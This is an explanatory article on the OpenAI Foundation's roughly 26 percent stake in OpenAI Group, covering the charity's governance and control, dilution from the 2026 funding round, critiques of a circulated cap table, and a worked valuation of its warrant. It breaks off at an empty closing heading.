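# The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI: what it is worth, who controls it and who benefits

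## How a charity came to own a quarter of OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the artificial intelligence company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as OpenAI, Inc., a research charity, and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money from investors. On 28 October 2025 the charity took its present name and exchanged its claim on the subsidiary's profits for ordinary shares amounting to about 26 percent of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that now runs the business. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, valued those shares at about $130 billion. He argued that the public gains from the arrangement because the charity will have more to give away as the company grows.

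Judging that argument takes a little charity law and a little corporate finance.

### Charities, shares and public benefit corporations

Unlike a business corporation, a charity has no shareholders who own it and can divide its profits among themselves. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's registry of charities, includes its founding certificate from December 2015. Under that certificate, the corporation has no capital stock, its property belongs irrevocably to its charitable purposes, and no part of its income or assets may enrich a director, an officer or any other private person. If the charity closes, whatever remains after its debts must pass to another charity or to a government for public use. The directors therefore look after the assets on behalf of the charity's beneficiaries. Under the early bylaws in the same filing, the board elected its own members,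 so no outside body of members or shareholders could vote them out.

In the United States, the job of challenging directors who neglect a charity's beneficiaries falls mainly to the state attorney general, a state's chief legal officer. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and that state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The charity also operates in California, whose attorney general has primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets in the state, including those of out-of-state charities, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Other people have less standing to bring a challenge. When Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, asked California's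 attorney general for permission to sue in the state's name, the office refused.

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It normally gives its holder a claim on the company's value and a vote on who directs it, but a company can create classes of shares that separate the two, as OpenAI has.

Ownership percentages also change when a company issues new shares. Suppose a charity holds 26 of a company's 100 shares and the company is worth $500 billion. The company then sells 25 new shares to an investor for $125 billion. The charity's 26 shares are now 20.8 percent of the 125 total, a reduction known as dilution. Its stake is still worth $130 billion, because the company is now worth $625 billion, but its share of future growth is a fifth smaller.

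A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the financial interests of shareholders. Delaware law leaves directors a lot of discretion over how to strike that balance. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter from former OpenAI employees, lawyers and nonprofit leaders, pointed out that only shareholders can sue over it, so the public cannot challenge the directors' decisions on this in court. OpenAI's rivals Anthropic and xAI chose the same legal form, but OpenAI's structure is unusual because a charity sits above the PBC.

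### Donations, then capped profits

OpenAI introduced itself as a nonprofit research company that would build "value for everyone rather than shareholders" (OpenAI, 2015). Its backers, including Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business, pledged $1 billion. OpenAI later counted $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk, plus computing credits and discounts (OpenAI, 2024). The founders did not expect a commercial arm, and the organization stated in its application for tax-exempt status that it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit organizations (Associated Press, *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*).

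The cost of computing changed that. By 2019 OpenAI's leaders estimated that they would need on the order of $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Donors were not going to give that much, and the nonprofit had no shares to sell. So it set up a subsidiary that it controlled, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money on special terms.

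OpenAI (2019) called the subsidiary a "capped-profit" company. Each investor agreed in advance to a maximum return, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. The limit for the first round of investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could collect up to $1 billion, an example TechCrunch gave at the time. If that investor's stake eventually earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $2 billion. With ordinary shares, the investor would keep all $3 billion.

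The first round raised a little over $100 million, so a cap of 100 times let those backers together take out more than $10 billion before the rest went to the charity. OpenAI was telling them that success would create far more than that. Later investors had to accept lower caps. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019, was not part of the first round. OpenAI negotiated each cap separately, and a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, quotes Altman putting the figure in "single digits" by 2021.

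After 2019, the nonprofit therefore controlled the subsidiary, held a capped stake received in return for the assets it transferred, and had the residual claim, meaning the right to everything above everybody's cap. The residual claim would be worth nothing if OpenAI became a moderately successful software firm, but could be worth most of the company if OpenAI did what its founders hoped. It did not entitle the nonprofit to regular income. OpenAI's lawyers later stressed in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the subsidiary had told investors it might reinvest all of its cash and never turn a profit.

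Other rules protected the charity's mission. Only a minority of its directors could hold financial stakes in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with that mission.

In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, but he returned before the end of the month. OpenAI's lawyers attribute his return to support from virtually all of the staff. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, instead stresses money, noting that Microsoft offered to hire everybody and that employees stood to lose a planned sale of their shares. Directors who had sought the dismissal then left the board. The two accounts are compatible, and under either one, the nonprofit had less power in practice to choose the company's leadership than its formal authority suggested.

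### The plan to end nonprofit control, and the reversal

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to replace the whole structure. It expected to need far more capital than it had imagined in 2019, and investors putting in that much wanted ordinary shares. Its lawyers later told California's attorney general that the old structure had kept many potential investors out, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it. In the largest case, half of the Japanese investor SoftBank's $40 billion investment depended on the restructuring and the end of the profit caps, according to the news summary *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*.

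Under the December plan, a new PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in it, hire a staff and pursue charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science. It would have a great deal of money but only a minority shareholder's authority over the company. Some accounts, including the same news summary, wrongly describe this as a plan to eliminate the nonprofit.

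Critics objected to the charity's loss of authority. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on AI policy, worried that a well-funded charity alongside the PBC would give the PBC room to turn into a "normal company", as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). The signers of the April 2025 open letter argued that no amount of money could serve the charity's purpose as well as control over one of the world's leading AI companies. They also pointed out that attorneys general supervise charities and not ordinary companies, so moving control out of the charity would also move it out of their reach. A second coalition petitioned California that month. In the text on the San Francisco Foundation's website, the petitioners argued that a California charity holds all of its assets in trust for its purpose and that OpenAI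 had been failing to protect them for years. OpenAI's lawyers denied this, replying that the charity's main assets were its stakes in the subsidiary and that nobody had diverted those.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, and credited conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. Delaware described both offices' role a little more firmly, as "engagement and prompting".

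OpenAI had changed only its plan for control, and the same announcement removed the profit caps that had been part of the 2019 arrangement. Altman said capped profits had made sense when a single AGI project looked likely to dominate, but no longer did in a world with many strong competitors. The nonprofit would keep its authority, give up its claim to everything above the caps, and receive a number of shares that OpenAI had not yet announced. Later that year, OpenAI said the shares would be worth more than $100 billion. Outsiders have had trouble judging the exchange, partly because OpenAI has never published the full terms of the caps.

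### Who held what on 28 October 2025

Both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the deal, on conditions that mostly concern safety and the nonprofit's authority, and OpenAI completed it on 28 October. The percentages below come from OpenAI's *Our structure*. The dollar figure for Microsoft comes from Fortune, and the one for employees and other investors is calculated from the total of about $500 billion that the other two dollar figures imply.

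| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group | Approximate value | Power to appoint directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion | All of them |
| Microsoft | about 27% | $135 billion | None |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion | None |

The Foundation's power to appoint the board, shown in the last column, comes from its Class N shares, which nobody else holds, and does not depend on its 26 percent stake. If OpenAI sells new shares and that stake shrinks, the Foundation still appoints the board. It also holds a warrant, a right to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

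In addition to its shares, Microsoft will continue to receive roughly 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue until a panel of experts verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Altman reportedly took no shares.

### Owning, controlling and benefiting

People who argue about the deal tend to conflate three questions: who owns the company's value, who controls the company, and who benefits. These questions have different answers, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about another.

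The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, owns 26 percent of OpenAI, a stake valued at $130 billion. No member of the public holds any of these shares or can demand a payment from them. People who call the $130 billion money for the public are assuming that the public benefits from the stake because a charity owns it.

Control depends on who picks the directors and what those directors may decide, and it can be entirely separate from ownership. The December 2024 plan would have left the nonprofit with a valuable stake but no control. The closing instead gave it the right to appoint every director of the company, along with barely a quarter of the value. Even so, the Foundation's control is less clear than that right suggests, because at closing all but one of its own directors also sat on the company's board.

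People who own no stake in OpenAI can benefit from the Foundation's grants, though grants can lag far behind wealth. At the end of 2025 the Foundation's shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion, and its grants for the year came to about $41 million, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation had held the new shares for only two months, so it is too early to judge its giving by this ratio. People can also benefit without any charitable spending. When OpenAI's lawyers defended the company's record in May 2025, they relied heavily on the more than 500 million people who were using ChatGPT, many of them for free.

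OpenAI says the stake and the warrant together leave the Foundation "positioned to be the single largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success". Microsoft held slightly more than the Foundation at closing, so on those holdings the claim depends on the warrant paying out. "Beneficiary" here refers to the Foundation as a shareholder, whereas in charity law the beneficiary is the public.

Critics respond that the deal leaves insiders in control and gives the public only promises. Transformer's explainer described the two boards as virtually identical and their members as largely deferring to Altman. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer in his suit against OpenAI, compared the deal to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos, the Daily Journal reported. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claim for breach of charitable trust on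 that ground without ruling on the merits, according to Fortune (2026).

Some critics are more measured. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, though still contrary to the charity's mission. Its signers worry most that the power to hire and fire directors will mean very little if those who sit on both boards are loyal to the company first.

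OpenAI and its critics could both be right, because OpenAI's answer is mostly about ownership and the critics' is mostly about control. A charity could become the largest shareholder in one of the world's most valuable companies while a small group ran both. It would still be unclear how much of the money reached anyone else.

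## Working out what the shares are worth

The value of the Foundation's shares is the percentage of OpenAI Group it owns multiplied by the value of the whole company. Multiplying the number of shares it holds by the price of one share gives the same answer. Either way, both inputs have to come from the same date. Combining a percentage from one month with a valuation from another is an easy way to get a wrong figure.

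On 28 October 2025, the Foundation's 26 percent stake in OpenAI Group, then valued at $500 billion, was worth the $130 billion that OpenAI announced. The later steps are easier to follow with share counts, so this example assumes that OpenAI Group had 10 billion shares in October, a round number chosen for illustration, and that the Foundation held 2.6 billion of them. Each share would then have been worth $50.

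A percentage also depends on which shares are counted in the total. Private companies usually sell investors preferred shares, which carry extra rights and can convert into ordinary shares, and promise employees shares that they will receive later. An "as-converted" count treats the preferred shares as already converted. A "fully diluted" count adds the shares that the company has promised but not yet issued. If 1 billion of the 10 billion shares in the example were only promised, leaving them out would raise the Foundation's stake from 26 percent to 28.9 percent, even though it held the same number of shares. Two sources can therefore correctly report different percentages for the same holding on the same day.

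### The tax filing for the end of 2025

The next valuation comes from the Foundation's tax filing, which covers its finances as of 31 December 2025. The New York Times obtained the filing and reported on it in December 2026. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity. The $167 billion in the headline also includes $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, a separate asset that needs its own valuation.

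To find the company value behind the equity figure, run the October sum backwards:

$140.2 billion ÷ 0.26 = $539 billion

That is about 8 percent more than in October, or roughly $54 a share in the example. The result holds only if the Foundation still owned 26 percent at the end of the year, which it probably did. Microsoft still held approximately 27 percent on 31 December, according to a summary of its quarterly report by Game Industry Library (2026), and a large issue of new shares would have lowered that percentage. A higher share value is also a simpler explanation than a larger stake. If the company had still been worth $500 billion, the Foundation would have needed 28 percent of it to reach $140.2 billion, and holders other than Microsoft would have had to give up the extra two points.

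The $539 billion figure is approximate, because "about 26 percent" could mean anything from 25.5 to 26.5 percent, which would put the company's value between $529 billion and $550 billion. The figure is also an estimate made for a filing, and no buyer had offered $140.2 billion for the shares.

The filing's $140.2 billion figure is easy to misread because it was out of date when most people first saw it. The filing became news eleven months after the date it describes, and by then OpenAI had raised money at a much higher price. The Times noted that the figure had almost certainly risen since.

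The other is the starting point. The Foundation's assets seem to have grown ten-thousandfold in a year, mostly because the figure for the start of 2025, about $14 million, evidently left out its claim on the subsidiary's profits. The nonprofit already held that claim in January and exchanged it in October for shares, which the filing does include at their estimated value. How much richer or poorer the exchange left the charity depends on what the old claim was worth, which can't be worked out from the $14 million.

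### What the March 2026 round did to the stake

On 31 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it had closed a funding round in which investors committed $122 billion (OpenAI, 2026). The investors and OpenAI valued the company at $852 billion with the new investment included (the "post-money" valuation), or $730 billion without it (the "pre-money" valuation).

The new shares make up 122/852 of the enlarged company, or 14.3 percent. Everybody who owned shares before the round now shares the remaining 85.7 percent, so each earlier percentage shrinks in that proportion. For the Foundation:

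26% × (1 − 122/852) = 22.3%

22.3% × $852 billion = $190 billion

In the share example, the $730 billion valuation makes each of the 10 billion existing shares worth $73. At that price, $122 billion buys 1.67 billion new shares, for a total of 11.67 billion. The Foundation still has 2.6 billion shares, which are now 22.3 percent of the total and worth $190 billion.

So the stake was worth about $50 billion more than the figure in the tax filing, even though the percentage fell by almost four points. A shortcut is to multiply the old percentage by the pre-money valuation, since 26 percent of $730 billion is also about $190 billion.

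The Foundation's old 26 percent stake is worth about $190 billion at the new valuation of $852 billion, which includes $122 billion that other people have just put in. The common mistake is to multiply 26 percent by the full $852 billion. The result, about $222 billion, is $32 billion too high because it includes 26 percent of the new money.

The $190 billion estimate assumes that the Foundation bought no new shares, which seems safe because it is not among the investors OpenAI named. It also assumes that OpenAI issued few other shares between October and March. Rounding matters here too, since a starting percentage anywhere from 25.5 to 26.5 gives a stake between $186 billion and $193 billion.

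The percentage calculation also assumes that OpenAI has received the whole $122 billion, but some of it may never arrive. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI listing its shares or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Without that $35 billion, the round would total $87 billion and the Foundation would own 23.2 percent of OpenAI.

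### Checking the percentage against Microsoft's filings

As a listed company, Microsoft has to tell its shareholders about large investments. New OpenAI shares dilute Microsoft's stake and the Foundation's in the same proportion, so readers can use Microsoft's regular reports to check the Foundation's percentage.

In its quarterly report for 31 March 2026, the day the round closed, Microsoft still put its holding at approximately 27 percent. In its annual report for the year to 30 June, it gave an "approximate 25% interest on an as-converted basis" and attributed the year's decline in its ownership to the recapitalization and "other funding activity". If the Foundation's share fell in the same proportion between October and June, it went from 26 percent to about 24 percent (26 × 25/27).

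That is higher than the 22.3 percent calculated above. Microsoft may have bought shares in the round, since OpenAI listed it as a participant. But full dilution would have reduced its stake to 23.1 percent, and getting back to 25 percent at the round's price would have cost about $16 billion. A purchase of that size is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's reported funding commitments for the investment, which totaled $13 billion both before and after the round.

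More likely, OpenAI had not yet issued all the new shares, because some of the money was still to come. The table shows how the percentages change with the amount of new money counted, assuming every new share is sold at the price set in March.

| New money counted | Company value | Foundation's share | Microsoft's share | Value of Foundation's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $730 billion | 26.0% | 27.0% | $190 billion |
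| $58 billion | $788 billion | 24.1% | 25.0% | $190 billion |
| $87 billion (without Amazon's conditional part) | $817 billion | 23.2% | 24.1% | $190 billion |
| $122 billion | $852 billion | 22.3% | 23.1% | $190 billion |

If Microsoft's stake was exactly 25 percent, about $58 billion of new money had come in. But Microsoft rounds its figures, and if it began at 27.45 percent, the $87 billion row would leave it just above 24.5 percent, which also rounds to 25. Its accounting rules also let it record investments of this kind up to three months late, so the filings don't show exactly how much had come in by June. They suggest a Foundation stake between 22.5 and 25.5 percent, with 24 percent as the middle estimate. The stake should fall toward 22.3 percent if the rest of the money arrives.

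The last column of the table does not change, because new investors pay the full price for every share they receive. The amount they have invested does affect how much the Foundation gains from any later growth. If the company added another $1 trillion in value, a 24.1 percent stake would gain $241 billion, while a 22.3 percent stake would gain $223 billion.

Multiplying the 24.1 percent from Microsoft's filings by the $852 billion valuation gives $205 billion, which is also wrong. The valuation counts all of the money, while the percentage reflects only the part OpenAI had received.

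Microsoft's accounts don't show the market value of OpenAI's shares either. At the end of June, Microsoft recorded all its investments of this type, including OpenAI, at $12.0 billion, while a quarter of OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion at the March price. The figures differ because Microsoft bases its figure on the assets minus debts shown in OpenAI's accounts, which has little to do with what investors will pay for a share.

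### The ownership table that circulated in April

Soon after the round closed, a table purporting to list every OpenAI shareholder began to circulate. It listed the Foundation's stake as 25.8 percent, worth about $220 billion, $30 billion more than the dilution calculation gives. The VC Corner's *OpenAI’s Cap Table Just Leaked. Here’s What’s Actually Inside* (2026) presented the table as a leak, but also quoted the document's label: "estimated/reconstructed" and "not an official disclosure".

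Several things might explain the gap, including Amazon's conditional $35 billion, but leaving that out raises the Foundation's stake only to 23.2 percent. Dilution would have left the Foundation with 25.8 percent only if OpenAI had issued less than $6 billion of new shares, and it had announced $122 billion.

A narrower share count could raise the Foundation's percentage more. If the table leaves out shares promised to employees, every percentage in it is higher than it would otherwise be. Raising the Foundation from 22.3 to 25.8 percent this way would require leaving out nearly 14 percent of all shares, which is possible for a company that pays its staff heavily in stock. But if the $852 billion valuation covers all shares, including promised ones, multiplying it by a percentage of a smaller total again overstates the stake.

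The most likely explanation is that whoever made the table applied a pre-round percentage to the post-round valuation. The Foundation held 26 percent before the round, close to the 25.8 percent figure, and 25.8 percent of $852 billion is about $220 billion.

The entry for SoftBank also suggests that the table's percentages are shares from before the March round. According to The VC Corner, the table showed SoftBank committing about $64.6 billion for 11.75 percent, with a gain of $50 billion so far. But 11.75 percent of $852 billion is $100 billion, a gain of only about $35 billion. The gain is roughly $50 billion if one uses the $730 billion pre-money valuation and excludes from SoftBank's investment the $30 billion it put into the March round. The Foundation's 25.8 percent is probably also a share from before the round. Its stake would then be worth 25.8 percent of $730 billion, or $188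 billion, which agrees with the dilution calculation.

The table also lists the Foundation's holding as 2.6 billion shares. This matches the illustration used here, but that is poor evidence that either number is real, since anyone who takes the published 26 percent and guesses a total of 10 billion shares will get 2.6 billion. An outsider's reconstruction from public information adds no new evidence and may add mistakes, so OpenAI's announcement and Microsoft's filings are more reliable wherever the table conflicts with them.

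### How much weight the price can bear

The $852 billion valuation comes from multiplying the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares. Investors put in $122 billion, and the other $730 billion is inferred from the price they paid.

Few investors set that price. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied $110 billion of the $122 billion. Amazon sells OpenAI cloud computing and Nvidia sells it chips, so both can profit from a well-funded OpenAI even if the shares do poorly, and might accept a higher price than a buyer who cared only about the shares. Fund managers such as Fidelity, BlackRock and T. Rowe Price, which don't sell OpenAI chips or cloud computing, also took part, which suggests that the price was not just a favor between business partners. But all the investors outside the big three together put in about $12 billion, roughly a sixteenth of the value of the Foundation's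 stake.

Shares may also carry different rights. Investors in private companies often get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything if the company is sold or closed. If only the March investors have that right and OpenAI is later sold for $400 billion, they would take back their $122 billion first. The other shareholders would divide the remaining $278 billion, and the Foundation, with 26 percent of the older shares, would get $72 billion. If all shares had equal rights, its 22.3 percent stake would bring in $89 billion.

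That example is hypothetical, but unequal rights do exist at OpenAI. Microsoft told its shareholders that its "liquidation rights and priorities differ from our underlying ownership interest". If the newest shares have protections that the Foundation's lack, the Foundation's shares are worth less than $73 each in the example, and $190 billion is somewhat too high. The difference is small while the company is doing well and grows if it does badly.

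A second price comes from August 2026, when OpenAI bought $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at an unchanged valuation of $852 billion, according to Webrazzi's *OpenAI, çalışanların elindeki 7 milyar dolarlık hisseyi satın aldı* (2026). This is better evidence than the March round in one respect, because employees normally hold ordinary shares without investors' protections. But a company that buys back its own shares has a large influence on the price, and it has good reason not to go below what its investors have just paid. The purchase also covered only 0.8 percent of the company. The Foundation's stake, worth $190 billion at that price, is about 27 times as large and might not sell for as much per share.

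The buyback itself would have barely changed the Foundation's position. If OpenAI cancelled the shares it bought, the Foundation's stake would rise from 22.3% to about 22.5%, but the company would have $7 billion less cash, so the value of the stake would stay the same.

In March OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year at that rate, so a valuation of $852 billion was about 35 times annual revenue. By the end of November the annual rate had reached about $50 billion, EconoTimes reported, which makes the same valuation about 17 times revenue. On that measure the Foundation's shares look cheaper than they did in March. But the annual rate was no higher than two months earlier, and revenue for the quarter was running nearly 20 percent below OpenAI's internal projections. Investors who pay 35 times revenue are counting on fast growth, and they will pay less for the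 shares if they expect growth to slow.

The value of the stake depends heavily on that judgment. At 12 times the November revenue, OpenAI would be worth $600 billion and a 22.3 percent stake $134 billion, close to the October 2025 figure. At 25 times, the company would be worth $1.25 trillion and the stake $279 billion. Both multiples are hypothetical, but neither would be unusual for a fast-growing technology company, and the choice between them changes the stake's value far more than any of the disputes about percentages would.

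It is therefore reasonable to say the stake is worth about $190 billion at the price that investors paid in March 2026 and OpenAI paid in August. A later funding round would give a newer price. If OpenAI lists its shares, its prospectus (the disclosure document for new investors) should also state how many shares the Foundation holds and what rights they carry, which would make most of the estimates above unnecessary.

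## Valuing the warrant

Besides its shares, the Foundation owns a warrant, which OpenAI describes as a right to buy shares at a set price. If the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in October 2040, the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity". It gets more shares the further the price is above that level when the warrant expires, and none if the price is below it.

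OpenAI has not published the number of shares the warrant covers, the exact price, or the settlement terms. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that nobody outside the company knows what "significant" means. The California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI doesn't mention the warrant. In *An Eye on OpenAI*, a note for the research firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) marked the company down partly because investors can't tell how much the warrant would dilute them.

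A prospectus could disclose how many shares the warrant covers, but OpenAI filed its listing papers confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Altman has since put the listing off until 2027, Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. Rolfes expects the prospectus to leave out the share count, but it may be included, since US rules ordinarily require a company listing for the first time to state how many shares its outstanding warrants cover.

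The missing terms could decide whether the warrant pays anything. Suppose the share price reaches 15 times its starting level in 2035 and falls back to nine times by October 2040. If only the final price counts, as OpenAI's wording suggests, the Foundation gets nothing. It is also unclear what happens if someone buys OpenAI before then.

### From a share price to a number of shares

The holder of an ordinary warrant pays the set price in cash and receives the full number of shares. That would be awkward for a charity whose wealth is nearly all in OpenAI stock. It also doesn't fit OpenAI's description, because the number of shares would be the same however far the price had risen. The description fits a warrant settled in shares, where the company hands over only enough shares to cover the holder's profit:

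shares received = N × (S − K) ÷ S, if S is above K; otherwise none

N is the number of shares the warrant covers, S is the share price at expiry, and K is the set price. The right to buy N shares at K is worth N × (S − K), and dividing by S converts that amount into shares.

In the example used so far, OpenAI Group had 10 billion shares at $50 each in October 2025, so K is $500. N has to be a guess. With N at 1 billion, a tenth of the October total, the results are:

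| Share price in October 2040 | Multiple of starting price | Shares received | Value of those shares | Value of the Foundation's existing 2.6 billion shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 8 | None | $0 | $1.04 trillion |
| $600 | 12 | 167 million | $100 billion | $1.56 trillion |
| $1,000 | 20 | 500 million | $500 billion | $2.6 trillion |

Under this formula, the warrant would release few shares at the tenfold mark, though people sometimes picture that mark as the trigger for a large block. At $505 a share, the Foundation would receive just under 10 million shares, worth $5 billion, which is less than half a percent of what it already held. The warrant becomes large only if the price rises well past the mark.

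If the company still had the 11.67 billion shares it had after the March 2026 round, issuing 500 million more under the warrant would reduce every other shareholder's stake by about 4 percent of its size. The Foundation's stake would rise from 22.3 percent to 25.5 percent, so even at 20 times the starting price, the warrant would not quite restore the 26 percent the Foundation held at closing.

### How fast the company would have to grow

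A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of 16.6 percent a year. The $73 price in March 2026 was already 1.46 times the starting price, so the price would need to grow 14.1 percent a year for the rest of the period. OpenAI has since been trying to raise up to $20 billion at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). That would be about $107 a share in the example, or 2.1 times the starting price. But OpenAI had sought a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion in September and lowered its target when investors showed less interest than it expected.

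These are growth rates for the price of one share. If OpenAI keeps issuing shares, the value of the whole company has to grow faster. If the share count grows by 3 percent a year, there will be 1.56 times as many shares after 15 years. For the share price to rise tenfold, the company would then have to be worth 15.6 times as much, or $7.8 trillion instead of $5 trillion, which requires growth of 20.1 percent a year. Three percent is not an extreme assumption for OpenAI, since the March round alone would add nearly 17 percent to the share count once all the money arrives.

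Taylor's description of the warrant as extra ownership when the company "reaches a valuation milestone" is therefore a little misleading. If OpenAI had 11.67 billion shares and was worth $5 trillion, ten times its October 2025 valuation, each share would be worth about $428. That is only 8.6 times the starting price, so the warrant would pay nothing.

### How it could be worth $26.8 billion already

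The Foundation's tax filing lists $26.8 billion in rights to OpenAI shares, even though the share price at the end of 2025 was only about 8 percent above its starting level. These rights are probably the warrant, because the New York Times, in the passage Slashdot quotes, treats them as separate from the equity and from the 26 percent stake, and OpenAI has not announced any other right for the Foundation to receive shares. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing, calls them warrants, but it relies on the Times and so adds little independent support.

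A right that would pay nothing today can still be worth something because it might pay later. Suppose an OpenAI share will be worth either $1,000 in October 2040, with a probability of 10 percent, or $5.70, with a probability of 90 percent. The average is about $105. At an interest rate of 4.5 percent, a dollar paid in October 2040 is worth about 51 cents at the end of 2025, so the share is worth about $54 at the end of 2025, which matches the price implied by the filing. The right to buy that share for $500 pays $500 in the good outcome and nothing in the bad one. Its average payoff is $50, which is worth about $26 at the end of 2025. A warrant on 1 billion shares would then be worth about $26 billion, close to the reported figure.

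Appraisers usually allow for a whole range of future prices. The standard tool is the Black–Scholes formula, which gives the value of a right to buy one share:

value = S × Φ(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × Φ(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] ÷ (σ√T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

Here S is the current share price, K the set price, r the interest rate and T the number of years left. Φ is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below the number in brackets. σ is volatility, which measures how widely the share price swings from year to year. Large, stable companies often have a volatility of 20 to 30 percent, while young technology companies can exceed 60 percent. OpenAI's shares don't trade every day, so an appraiser has to choose a figure, normally by looking at similar listed companies.

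The next table uses a share price of $54, a set price of $500, a term of 14.8 years, an interest rate of 4.5 percent and no dividends.

| Volatility | Value of the right to one share | Chance that the price ends above $500 | Shares the warrant must cover to be worth $26.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $4.90 | 2.7% | 5.4 billion |
| 40% | $12.20 | 3.7% | 2.2 billion |
| 50% | $20.40 | 3.8% | 1.3 billion |
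| 60% | $28.30 | 3.4% | 0.95 billion |
| 80% | $40.60 | 2.0% | 0.66 billion |

Doubling the volatility from 30 to 60 percent makes the warrant almost six times as valuable. The chance of a payment hardly changes, and most of the extra value comes from a few outcomes in which the share price ends very high.

The probabilities in the table are meant for pricing and are lower than a realistic forecast would be, because the formula assumes that shares earn only the interest rate on average. If investors expect OpenAI shares to return 12 percent a year, the chance of ending above $500 is roughly one in ten at volatilities between 40 and 60 percent.

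The table also gives a rough idea of how many shares the warrant covers. At 30 percent volatility, it would have to cover more than half as many shares as the company had, which is hard to believe. At volatilities more typical of a young technology company, it would cover between 7 and 13 percent of the October share count. But the Times's wording, "rights to about $26.8 billion in OpenAI shares", could also mean that the shares under the warrant, rather than the warrant itself, were worth $26.8 billion at the December price. In that case the warrant would cover about 500 million shares, or 5 percent of the count, and at 60 percent volatility it would have been worth only $14 billion.

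OpenAI's accounts could provide a cross-check. Audited figures for 2025, which Zitron (2026) published in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, include a $41.55 billion loss from changes in the value of convertible interests and a "warrant liability". That liability could be OpenAI's entry for the Foundation's warrant, but the published figures don't show who holds the warrant or how much of the loss came from it.

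The $167 billion in the headlines includes the warrant's estimated value, although nobody can spend that value and the warrant will most likely end up worth nothing. The estimate also changes by a larger percentage than the share price. Assuming 60 percent volatility, the 35 percent rise in the share price by March 2026 would have raised the warrant's value by about 46 percent, to roughly $39 billion.

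### Whether the Foundation becomes the largest beneficiary

Microsoft started with slightly more shares than the Foundation, so OpenAI's claim that the Foundation will be the "single largest long-term beneficiary" depends mainly on the warrant. In the example, Microsoft has 2.7 billion shares and the Foundation has 2.6 billion. If neither buys or sells shares, the Foundation overtakes Microsoft only if the warrant gives it more than 100 million shares.

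With N at 1 billion, the Foundation catches up once the share price passes 11.1 times its starting level. The price would have to pass 12.5 times that level if the warrant covered 500 million shares, and 16.7 times if it covered 250 million. At 100 million shares or fewer, the Foundation would never catch up, because the formula always delivers fewer shares than the warrant covers.

Microsoft also collects a share of OpenAI's revenue. Rolfes reports that the two companies agreed in April 2026 to cap those payments at $38 billion through 2030. If N is 1 billion, counting the full $38 billion as a benefit moves the crossing point from 11.1 to about 12 times the starting price.

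If holdings stay as they were in October 2025, OpenAI's claim will be true only if the company does extremely well, which has perhaps a one in ten chance on the assumptions above. In the more likely outcomes, Microsoft stays slightly ahead. The claim could also come true without the warrant if Microsoft sold little more than one percent of the company. But the Foundation also has to sell shares to give away its wealth, and each share it sells before 2040 widens the gap that the warrant has to close.

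"Single largest" also suggests a bigger share than the Foundation would have. Even if the share price rose without limit, a warrant on 1 billion shares would raise the Foundation's stake to only 28.4 percent of the company, based on the March 2026 share count. Its claim under the old capped-profit structure had no such ceiling.

### What the warrant rewards

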